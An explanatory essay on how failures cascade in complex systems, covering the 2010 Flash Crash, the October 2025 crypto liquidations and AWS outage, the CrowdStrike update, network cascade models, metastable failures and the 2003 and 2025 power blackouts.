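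Choosing that program was partly a human decision, and a questionable one. In an earlier sale of this kind, the same company mixed manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time it took about 20 minutes. A New York Times report reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) adds that Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm but Waddell & Reed set its parameters. According to the company's statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, its managers feared that Europe's debt crisis would spread and decided to reduce their exposure quickly. They could have known that ignoring the price was risky, but they could hardly have known how other firms' programs would pass the contracts around.

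### Five seconds in Chicago, and pennies in New York

The last part of the futures crash happened too fast for anyone to follow. In Senate testimony for CME Group, which owns the exchange, Duffy (2010) described a fall of 12.75 points, over one per cent of the price, in about half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts. Around 5.7 million contracts changed hands that day, so a tiny fraction of the day's trading was enough to move the whole index once the bids had gone.

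The exchange's safeguard against chains of stop orders then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (IFM, 2011). The market reopened with a bid of 1056.50 and rose more than 40 points in three minutes, according to CME Group. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, although bargain hunters might have arrived a few seconds later anyway.

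In the share market, many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move so that a person could check what was going on. This is sensible for one firm, but the sudden fall reached all of them at about the same moment, and many stopped together. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms came back offering worse prices, some traded by hand and could follow only a few shares, and a significant number left the market.

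Sell orders, including stop orders from small investors, kept arriving after the real bids for some shares had gone. These orders were filled at "stub quotes", the absurdly low or high prices that market makers post because the rules require them always to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000 each. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes had stayed within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

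The crash therefore had two nearly opposite mechanisms. Programs in the futures market traded too much with one another, while too many programs in the share market stopped trading. The share market is the clearer example of a joint failure, because the component that caused the damage there was a safety device working as its owner intended.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010) objected to the regulators' focus on a single seller, arguing that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a program that aims at 9 per cent of volume will stay near 9 per cent however much damage it does, and the total includes all the contracts that HFT firms were trading back and forth among themselves.

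Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings for more than a few minutes sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while similar investors on the buying side bought only about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in that time, so on paper, removing its sales would close the gap of about 30,000. But the other sellers still sold about 45,000 contracts, and net selling by such investors was about 15 times its usual level.

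The program's later sales also suggest that it was not the whole explanation. When trading resumed, it sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in under six minutes, more than twice as fast as before the pause, yet the price rose throughout. Fast selling did the most harm when buyers were scarce, so a full explanation must also account for why they were scarce.

Many people blamed high-frequency trading (HFT) for the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) tested this with records that identified the account behind every regular trade in the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May. They classed 16 very active accounts as HFT and 179 slower ones as market makers, then measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. On the three ordinary days before the crash, the HFT accounts bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price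 rose by the smallest possible step than in a second when it stayed still. The market makers instead bought as the price fell.

During the 13 minutes of falling prices on 6 May, the HFT accounts' trading pattern hardly changed. Their combined holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and Kirilenko and colleagues say that a reader shown the charts without dates could not pick out the day of the crash. They conclude that HFT worsened the crash but did not cause it. On any day, these programs tend to take the last few contracts at the best price just before it moves. This speeds up small, soon-reversed price changes in a calm market, but in an already falling market it uses up bids that slower traders need.

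This is good evidence that ordinary behaviour can have an extraordinary result, but the test covered only thirteen minutes and could have missed a modest change in behaviour. The records are confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues doubt that outsiders will ever be able to check the results. The regulators' report does not independently support the finding, because its account of how the crash began drew partly on an early version of the same paper.

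Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, look instead at the arbitrageurs, whose trades in effect let a futures seller reach buyers in the share market. If the arbitrageurs stop trading, the seller has to rely on bidders in the Chicago futures market, and the price has to fall much further to attract them. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence that this link broke down "suggestive".

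This partly conflicts with the regulators' report, in which arbitrage carried the fall from futures into shares. Firms doing this arbitrage told the regulators that they were still buying futures and selling shares during the steepest part of the decline. But interviews are a poor guide to what happened within particular seconds, and some firms may have continued while others stopped. Arbitrage could have spread the fall at first, and its breakdown could then have made the fall deeper. If so, loosening the coupling between the two markets would have protected shares at the expense of whoever was selling futures. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* proposes watching arbitrage for early signs of trouble, much as seismologists watch for the mild waves that arrive before an earthquake's damaging ones.

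### A manipulator in the market

In April 2015, the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini market. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the CFTC, on the day of the crash his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price, moved them whenever the price moved, and at times accounted for more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

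The plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but not how far he moved the price on 6 May. The CFTC claimed only that he contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders that was one of the conditions for the crash. By its own account, he had switched the program off by about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. His orders earlier in the afternoon might still have led some buyers to withdraw bids and not replace them. The summary of the 2010 report does not mention spoofing, which suggests either that his effect was small or that the investigators missed it.

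If Sarao's effect was large, the crash did not happen among honest traders, but it would still be reasonable to say that nobody intended it. His technique earned money from small price moves, and he used it on many other days when the market did not crash. The crash would also suggest that the market was too tightly coupled, since one trader's manipulation could contribute so much to a collapse.

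The answer would change if he had understood the chain of reactions and set it off on purpose. A joint failure that somebody triggers deliberately is an attack, even though the mechanism is the same. On Amazon, once Eisen could predict two sellers' prices to five significant digits, he and his friends began to think of ways to exploit them.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Traders on cryptocurrency exchanges often hold futures worth many times their deposit. Someone who deposits $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin has lost $800 after an 8 per cent fall. Around that point, the exchange automatically closes the position to keep the loss from exceeding the deposit, selling about $9,200 of bitcoin into a falling market. This resembles a stop order, except that the trader may never have chosen the price and the sale is about nine times the deposit.

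On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrency prices fell, exchanges began to liquidate positions, and the forced sales pushed prices down to levels that triggered more liquidations.

Two other rules made this worse. Some exchanges let traders deposit other tokens as security and revalued them continuously, so a trader could lose a position because the security had fallen in value, even if the bet itself had not. When an exchange cannot close losing positions at a price that covers the losses, and its reserve fund is not enough, it may also forcibly close some of the winning positions on the other side, which traders call auto-deleveraging. This protects the exchange, but a winning position may be somebody's hedge. Closing it exposes the position it was protecting, and the next price move may liquidate that too.

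The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in 24 hours, belonging to about 1.6 million traders. This is the size of the positions, not the money lost, so the bitcoin trader above would add more than $9,000 to the count after losing at most $1,000. CoinGlass warned that the true figure for liquidations was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, did not report all of them.

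Much of the argument since then has been about Binance. USDe, a token designed to stay close to one dollar, fell to about 65 cents there but stayed much nearer a dollar on other exchanges. Binance valued USDe collateral at the price on its own exchange, so it liquidated traders whose collateral was still worth nearly its full value elsewhere. Critics see this as a main cause of the crash. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation but maintained that prices across the market had hit bottom at about 21:20 UTC, about 15 minutes before the worst of USDe's fall.

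If Binance's timing is right, the mispriced token cannot have started the crash, although it could still have ruined traders who had survived the first wave. Some traders suspected that someone had deliberately attacked this weakness. Prices alone cannot show whether they were right, because sales by an attacker and by a frightened investor look the same on a price chart. That would require account-level records of who sold what, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for the E-mini.

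## How a local failure spreads

How far a wave of forced sales spreads depends on how many more sales each sale causes. Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average. One failure then leads to an average of *r* failures in the next round and *r*² in the round after that, so the expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …. If *r* is below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − *r*). Mathematicians call this model a branching process.

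| Further failures per failure (*r*) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it by only a tenth but makes the expected cascade ten times as large. At *r* = 1, every round has the same expected size as the last, so the sum grows without limit. Each cascade still dies out eventually, but a few grow so large that the average size is infinite. Above 1, a cascade may continue until it runs out of components, or it may stop early by chance. If the number of further failures caused by each failure follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events, a cascade with *r* at 1.1 has only about an 18 per cent chance of not stopping early.

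Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. When *r* is 0.99, the average size is 100, but about 37 per cent of cascades stop at the first failure. A run of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that *r* is low.

If *S* components fail at the start instead of one, the expected total is *S*/(1 − *r*). A large accident can come from a high *r*, a large *S*, or both.

The branching model assumes that *r* never changes, that each failure acts independently, and that there are always more components left to fail. In practice, *r* falls when operators step in and rises when they run out of slack. A component may also survive one failed neighbour but not two, which the model can't represent.

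### Thresholds

*Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions* draws the same distinction. In a threshold model, the chance that a failure brings down a neighbour depends on which of that neighbour's other neighbours have already failed. Watts proposed the best-known model of this kind in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). He meant it to cover fads and collective action as well as infrastructure failures.

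In Watts's model, each component is linked to some neighbours and fails once the share of them that have failed reaches a threshold. If the threshold is one quarter, a component with four neighbours or fewer fails as soon as one of them does, while a component with five to eight neighbours fails after two of them do. According to *Local cascades induced global contagion*, Watts called components that a single failed neighbour can cause to fail "vulnerable" and more resistant ones "stable".

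A single failure can spread widely only if vulnerable components have links to other vulnerable components. To find *r*, follow one link away from a failed component. If it leads to a vulnerable component with *k* links, that component fails too, and *k* − 1 links lead onwards. The average number of onward links is

*r* = Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*P*(*k*) / *z*,

where *P*(*k*) is the share of components with *k* links, *z* is the average number of links, and the sum covers only vulnerable components. Large cascades become possible when *r* passes 1, which is the condition that *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives for Watts's model. For a large network with random links and a threshold of one quarter, the formula gives these values:

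| Average links per component (*z*) | *r* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.37 |

Adding links to the network first raises the risk of a large cascade and then lowers it. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* explains that a network with too few links is split into separate fragments, so a cascade cannot leave the one where it began. If there are too many links, hardly any component depends enough on one neighbour to fail when that neighbour does. In this example, a single failure can start a large cascade only if components have between about 1.1 and 3.9 links on average.

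That safety applies only to small shocks. If enough components fail at the start, a large cascade can happen whatever the threshold, because many components lose several neighbours at once.

Watts's rule suits a bank with many small borrowers, where each extra borrower reduces the effect of any one default, but not a program that needs every service it depends on. A web page that cannot load without ten separate services fails when any of them does, so every extra service adds risk. If each service works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the page works about 99 per cent of the time.

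### Load that moves elsewhere

Failures can also spread because other components have to take over the failed component's work. Suppose three power lines each carry 60 units and have a limit of 80. If one line fails, the other two have to carry 90 units each, and both fail. To survive the loss of one of *n* equal lines, each line needs spare capacity of 1/(*n* − 1) of its normal load, which is 50 per cent for three lines and 10 per cent for eleven.

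*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) extended this idea to whole networks. In its model, every pair of components exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them, and a component's load is the number of these routes that pass through it. Each component can carry (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is the spare capacity. Motter and Lai removed one component, then repeatedly rerouted the traffic and removed every overloaded component until nothing else failed.

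In simulated networks of about 5,000 components, where a few hubs had far more links than the rest, removing one component at random usually did little damage. But with 20 per cent spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded components shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when components had twice the capacity they normally needed, such a removal shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than a fifth. A network in which every component had exactly three links suffered no cascades, even with only 5 per cent spare capacity.

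The next component to fail may be far from the last one, because traffic can take a long detour. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the same model to a map of the British high-voltage grid, where the loss of one line overloaded distant lines. An operator who watches only the neighbouring lines would miss these overloads. Researchers can simulate these distant effects, but *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) still calls a full mathematical account of them a challenge.

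Motter and Lai also tested a map of the western US grid, where removing one heavily loaded component left the largest connected part at less than half the size of the original network. This is better evidence about the network's structure than about blackouts, because the model sends load along the shortest routes, while electricity divides among all available paths. The model also leaves out grid operators, who generally plan for the loss of any single major line or power station and can cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, and it never restores failed components.

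### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks in which each component is paired with one in the other network, and the two depend on each other. A component works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

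When some components of system A fail, their partners in system B fail too. The failures in A also cut other components of A off from its main group, and the partners of those components fail as well. This breaks B into pieces, which causes more failures in A, and the process continues until no more components fail.

With four random links per component on average, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give the following course when 40 per cent of components fail at the start:

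| Round | Share still working |
|---|---|
| Start | 60% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 14 | 11% |
| 15 | 0% |

A single network would stop losing components with 53 per cent still working. In the pair, losses slow to about 1.4 percentage points a round midway through the cascade. An observer might think the cascade was dying out, but the losses then speed up again. If the initial failure takes out 35 per cent instead of 40, the cascade stops with about 46 per cent of components still working.

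A random network whose components have *z* links on average keeps a large connected group if at least 1/*z* of them survive the initial failure. For an interdependent pair of such networks, the minimum is about 2.46/*z*. With four links per component, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its components, but the pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent.

Hubs make a single network more resistant to random failures because they keep it connected. They make a pair of interdependent networks less resistant, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected component in the other and fail when that component does.

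The model probably overestimates the danger in most real systems. Buldyrev and colleagues assume that a component fails immediately when its partner does, but many hospitals and data centres have backup batteries and generators. The model also pairs components at random, whereas a sensible engineer would give the most important computers the most reliable power supply. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with almost the same title, also covers networks in which only some components depend on the other network.

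### Why more links can help or harm

Economists long disagreed about whether the financial system is safer when banks lend to many other banks. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) concluded in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that it depends on the size of the shock.

Suppose there are ten banks, each able to absorb a loss of 10 before it fails, and one bank fails owing money to others. The debts could form a ring, in which each bank owes money to only one other bank; a complete network, in which each bank owes the same amount to every other bank; or two separate groups of five, in which each bank owes money to the others in its group.

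| Loss passed on by the failed bank | Further failures in the ring | Further failures in the complete network | Further failures in two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 180 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

With a loss of 45, the complete network does best because nine banks lose 5 each and all survive. In the ring, one bank takes the whole loss, absorbs 10, fails and passes on 35, and the chain continues until the remaining loss is small enough to absorb. With a loss of 180, each bank in the complete network loses 20, so they all fail. Splitting the banks into two groups saves five of them because the loss cannot reach the other group.

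The total loss is 180 in both networks. In the complete network, the nine other banks absorb 90 of it, while in the divided network only four banks absorb losses, totaling 40. Depositors, workers and other creditors outside the banking system bear the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues rank networks by how many banks fail, but a depositor might rank them differently.

Their model also assumes unsecured loans, and its main results compare banks that all lend and borrow the same total amount. They warn that the role of the network depends on how its members interact. In models of industries that buy one another's products, for example, the unevenness of the links matters more than their density. Computer services differ again. Creditors share the loss on a debt, but if ten programs use a database that stops working, each of them loses the whole database. If one of ten identical servers fails, however,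 the other nine share its work, so extra servers can absorb small shocks much as extra creditors do.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. It stalls for ten seconds, so 8,000 requests pile up. The newest will wait about eight seconds for an answer, but the programs that sent the requests give up after two. If those programs did not retry, the service would clear the queue in 40 seconds, using its spare capacity of 200 requests a second.

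Instead, each program sends its request again, up to three times. Each original request can become four, so the load rises to 3,200 requests a second. The service works through its queue in order, so it spends almost all its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. The overload continues even though the stall is over and the number of users hasn't changed.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) called this a metastable failure, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) developed the idea. A trigger overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The loop may add load, as retries do, or reduce capacity. For example, a cache, which stores recent answers, may handle nine in ten requests that would otherwise go to a database. If the cache empties, the database receives ten times its usual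 load, and if its answers arrive too late, the cache stays empty.

Huang and colleagues also give a load limit below which a metastable failure cannot happen. If the feedback loop doesn't also reduce capacity, this limit is the system's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load.

| Retries allowed per request | Load from 800 original requests a second | Safe below |
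|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 333 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 250 |

Charapko (2024), one of Huang's co-authors, gives a similar example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750, but is safe only below 500. A service above its safe limit may still run well for years, because a failure also requires a trigger that is big enough and lasts long enough. Operators accept that risk because staying below the limit would mean paying for many idle machines.

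A metastable failure continues after its trigger ends. To stop the one in the example, the operators could refuse most requests until fewer than 250 a second were arriving, discard requests older than two seconds, or add capacity. A better precaution would be to limit retries to one for every ten original requests. The load could then never exceed 880 requests a second, and the service would recover from any stall by itself.

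Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 cases of metastable failure, plus one at Twitter that they had inside knowledge of. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported cases, and operators reduced the load directly in over 55 per cent. At least four of the 15 major outages in the previous decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, were metastable. These figures don't reliably show how common such failures are, because companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents and some reports lacked important details.

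Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, praised the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty, because control engineers and hospital researchers already knew about such problems. Huang and colleagues agree that the phenomenon is old. The definition is still useful because it gives operators a reason to look for the loop as well as the trigger. It may also help them find weak points in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable.

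### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in one AWS database service led to more than 14 hours of disruption in AWS's most popular region, northern Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the outage also disabled the messaging app Signal for hours. This account follows AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), and all times are Pacific.

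DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of computers. The addresses change often, so one program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for where to send traffic. A second program, the Enactor, puts the plans into effect. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor so that the work can continue if one fails.

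1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor began to delete plans much older than its own. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
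4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

The fault was a latent race condition, meaning that it depended on the order of events, and it could cause harm only with two Enactors. The extra copies of the Enactor that AWS had added for reliability made this failure possible, although they had presumably prevented others.

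Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. By then, the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, and from there to services that use EC2.

| Time | What went wrong | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | Programs could not connect to DynamoDB | DNS had no address for it |
| From 11:48 p.m. | EC2 gradually lost track of its physical servers | The program that tracked them needed DynamoDB |
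| 2:25 a.m. | EC2 still could not start new virtual computers | The tracking program was overloaded |
| From 5:30 a.m. | Load balancers, which divide traffic among computers, dropped some connections | New computers failed health checks because their network settings had not arrived |
| 6:21 a.m. | Network settings took longer and longer to arrive | A backlog had built up while EC2 was down |
| 7:04 a.m. | Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, lost capacity | The failed health checks made automation shut down some of its computers |

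EC2's trouble after 2:25 fits the definition of a metastable failure. The tracking program holds a temporary lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. Once DynamoDB was back, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that the renewals expired before it could finish them and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The trigger was gone, but the overload continued until engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted some of the machines running the program, which emptied their queues. They had no established procedure for this. By 5:28 the program had renewed all the leases.

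The backlog of network settings fits the definition less well. It was an ordinary queue that AWS cleared once engineers had reduced the load, and nothing in the company's report suggests that it was sustaining itself. The load balancers had their own feedback loop. Computers that kept failing and then passing their health checks added to the checking system's work, which slowed the system down and led it to take more healthy capacity out of service. Engineers ended the loop at 9:36 by turning off automatic removal. As in the Flash Crash, a safety mechanism made the failure worse by withdrawing many working components at once.

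AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier, similar outage in September 2015, which Huang and colleagues class as metastable. A network disruption and a surge in load triggered the outage, retries helped sustain it, and engineers had to pause some requests before they could add capacity.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, more than 8 million Windows computers began to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. They all ran CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, and had received the same faulty update. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

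CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the problem to a version of Falcon released that February. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also accepted anything in that field, so they did not expose the mismatch.

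On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did require a particular value in that field. The program that checked new rules approved it because that program was also written for 21 values. Falcon then tried to read a 21st value, past the end of the list in memory, and crashed the computers. If Falcon had checked the length of the list first, the computers would have kept running.

Several faults combined inside each computer, but the crashes did not spread from one computer to another. A simple way to tell a cascade from a common-cause failure is to ask whether the second component would have failed if the first had kept working. EC2 would have kept starting new computers if DynamoDB had kept working, so its failure was part of a cascade. The Falcon crashes had a common cause, because saving one computer would not have saved any other that had received the same file. In the branching formula,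 their *r* was close to zero and their *S* was more than 8 million.

Some of the later harm did spread, since a crashed check-in computer may delay passengers whose own computers still work. The AWS outage was also partly a common-cause failure. Two apps that stopped because both used DynamoDB did not bring each other down, so a researcher who studied only those two apps would call it a common-cause failure. As with the Millennium Bridge, the classification depends partly on what the analyst counts as part of the system.

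### Different remedies

Remedies for a cascade weaken the links between components or give people more time. AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove after failed health checks, and to restrict incoming work in part of EC2 when queues grew long. It also promised to fix the race condition and to test how EC2's tracking program recovers. None of these measures would help against a faulty file that crashes every computer directly.

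Reducing the number of components that share a fault at the same time limits the damage from a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers and watching for trouble before it continues. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the 8 million affected computers, about 80,000 would have crashed. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. CrowdStrike also fixed the fault by adding the missing value and a check on the length of the list.

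Backups help less when they can fail from the same cause. If two servers each fail independently on one day in 100, both fail together on about one day in 10,000. If a shared update also takes down both on one day in 1,000, joint failures become about 11 times as common. A third identical server would hardly help, because the same update would take it down too, but a spare that runs different software might. The same applies to AI agents that share one underlying model.

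Each kind of remedy has a drawback. Releasing security rules in stages leaves most customers unprotected against a new attack for longer. Running different software on each server means engineers have to understand more programs and more connections between them. After the AWS outage, InfoQ (2025) reported a debate about whether companies should spread their systems over several regions or leave public cloud services.

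Customers who already kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies during the outage, although they were not fully up to date. But services in other regions could still depend on northern Virginia. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, had a defect that made it check one common type of login through a service there, so customers in every region temporarily could not run queries with that type of login.

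## What "unpredictable" means

Redshift customers outside northern Virginia probably had no idea that their logins depended on a service there. To them the failure was unpredictable, but an AWS engineer who read the right code could have predicted it. The word can carry at least five different claims:

- Nobody could compute the outcome, even with complete information and unlimited time.
- Someone could compute the outcome of any one combination of events, but there are too many combinations to check. A thief can try any code on a lock with twenty dials, but not every code.
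- Each observer sees only some of the parts. Two pharmacists may each hand the same patient a safe drug, and only someone who saw both prescriptions would know that the drugs clash.
- Events move faster than people can respond. A diner who sees a glass tip off the table knows what will happen and still can't catch it.
- Nobody can foresee the single event, although people know roughly how often such events happen. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down this year, but not which ones.

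The remedies differ too. A faster computer can check more combinations, but it can't account for a prescription it never received. Power grids are a good test of all five claims because engineers understand the physics, operators keep records, and official panels investigate the largest failures in detail.

### Outcomes that nobody could compute

In *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, the physicist Crutchfield (2009) comes close to claiming that some failures cannot be computed. He argues that when many parts interact, people typically cannot predict the emergent properties of the whole, including fragility. An emergent property, such as a traffic jam, belongs to the whole and not to any of its parts.

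One of his reasons is deterministic chaos, in which a system follows exact rules but small differences grow exponentially. A standard example is to take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. An error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average, so runs that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 no longer resemble each other after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only about ten steps.

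Chaos limits how far ahead we can forecast, but anyone who knows the exact starting value can still compute the sequence. By contrast, the mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer certain questions about every possible program, the best known being whether the program will ever stop. But that result covers all programs and unlimited time. A grid operator wants to know whether one grid will survive the next minute, and a simulation can answer that if the model and the data are right.

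Crutchfield's other reason is that agents that learn may keep adapting to one another's changing strategies, so that the group oscillates and never settles. This applies better to markets, where traders adapt in this way, than to protective relays with fixed thresholds.

His essay gives examples but no proof, and he recommends models and simulations for finding emergent properties. The documented cases give the strong claim little support. The doubled packets, the $23 million book and the AWS race condition surprised the people involved, but each followed from a few rules that someone could have worked through on paper.

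### Too many combinations

Grid operators follow a rule called N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. This is easy to check, but checking every combination of several simultaneous losses soon becomes impractical. For a hypothetical grid with 10,000 components, a computer that needs a thousandth of a second per case could check every single loss in 10 seconds, but it would need about five years to check every combination of three losses and about 13,000 years to check every combination of four.

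| Components lost together | Combinations | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 50 million | 14 hours |
| 3 | 167 billion | 5 years |
| 4 | 416 trillion | 13,000 years |

The table ignores the order and timing of the losses, which would add many more cases. The claim is therefore correct as arithmetic, but its practical importance depends on whether engineers can find the dangerous combinations without checking the rest.

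Engineers can sometimes predict which disturbances will cascade. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) lists 185 possible disturbances in four simulated grids, such as a power plant disconnecting or a large customer switching off, and uses a quick calculation to rank them by how close each would bring other plants to disconnecting. In full simulations, 55 of the disturbances made further plants disconnect, and all 55 were in the top 31 per cent of the ranking. However, the method can only rank disturbances that somebody has listed, so it will miss any combination that nobody thought of.

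### The blackout of 14 August 2003

About 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power on a warm but ordinary summer afternoon. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its final report on the blackout in April 2004. Most of the early trouble was in the part of Ohio served by the utility FirstEnergy. MISO, the regional coordinator, was supposed to monitor that area.

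| Time (Eastern) | Events |
|---|---|
| 12:15 p.m. | Bad data upsets the program that MISO uses to estimate the state of the grid. An analyst fixes it but forgets to turn its automatic updates back on. |
| 1:31 | A generator at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shuts down. |
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working and gives no sign that it has stopped. |
| 3:05 | A major line sags into a tree and disconnects, at less than half its rated load. |
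| 3:32 and 3:41 | Two more major lines touch trees and disconnect. Smaller lines begin to overload. |
| 4:06 | A relay on a fourth major line reacts to the overload as if it were a short circuit, and disconnects the line. |
| 4:10 to 4:13 | The cascade crosses the Northeast. More than 500 generators shut down that afternoon. |

The alarm software failed because of a race condition, like the one at AWS 22 years later. Its maker, GE Energy, told the news site SecurityFocus in 2004 that two processes had accessed the same data at the same moment, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The two processes had to collide within a few thousandths of a second, and GE said the software had run for more than three million hours without the bug appearing. GE's engineers needed weeks to find it even though they knew it existed. The number of combinations did matter here, because no realistic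 amount of testing would have been sure to catch the bug.

The operators were used to hearing alarms when something went wrong, so they took silence to mean that all was well. Colleagues at other organisations called about failing lines, but FirstEnergy's staff trusted their own screens. Its computer staff knew that a server had failed, but they restarted it without checking with the control room that the alarms were working again.

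Some of what went wrong was no secret before that day:

- Trees had helped to start two large blackouts in western North America in 1996, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath its own lines.
- The area around Cleveland and Akron was short of local equipment for supporting the voltage. The task force blamed FirstEnergy for not studying this properly.

Other things were hidden:

- Nobody knew about the bug in the alarm software.
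- For more than an hour, the operators did not know that their alarms had failed.
- Nobody could have said which line would touch which tree, or how relays hundreds of miles away would respond.

The grid still met the N-1 rule just before the first of the three lines failed at 3:05. The task force judged that by 3:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout. People had most of an hour to see the problem and act, but they lacked information. Only in the last few minutes did events move too fast for them to respond.

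### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a mild, sunny Monday. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel of 49 experts took almost a year to finish the investigation.

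The cause was reactive power, the energy that equipment on an alternating-current grid passes back and forth with the grid in every cycle. It does no lasting work, but equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that at a typical proportion, cutting output by 500 megawatts would reduce the reactive power absorbed by about 100 units.

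Plants also have relays that protect their equipment by disconnecting them when the voltage gets too high. These relays create a positive feedback loop. When a plant disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises at neighbouring plants and their relays disconnect them too.

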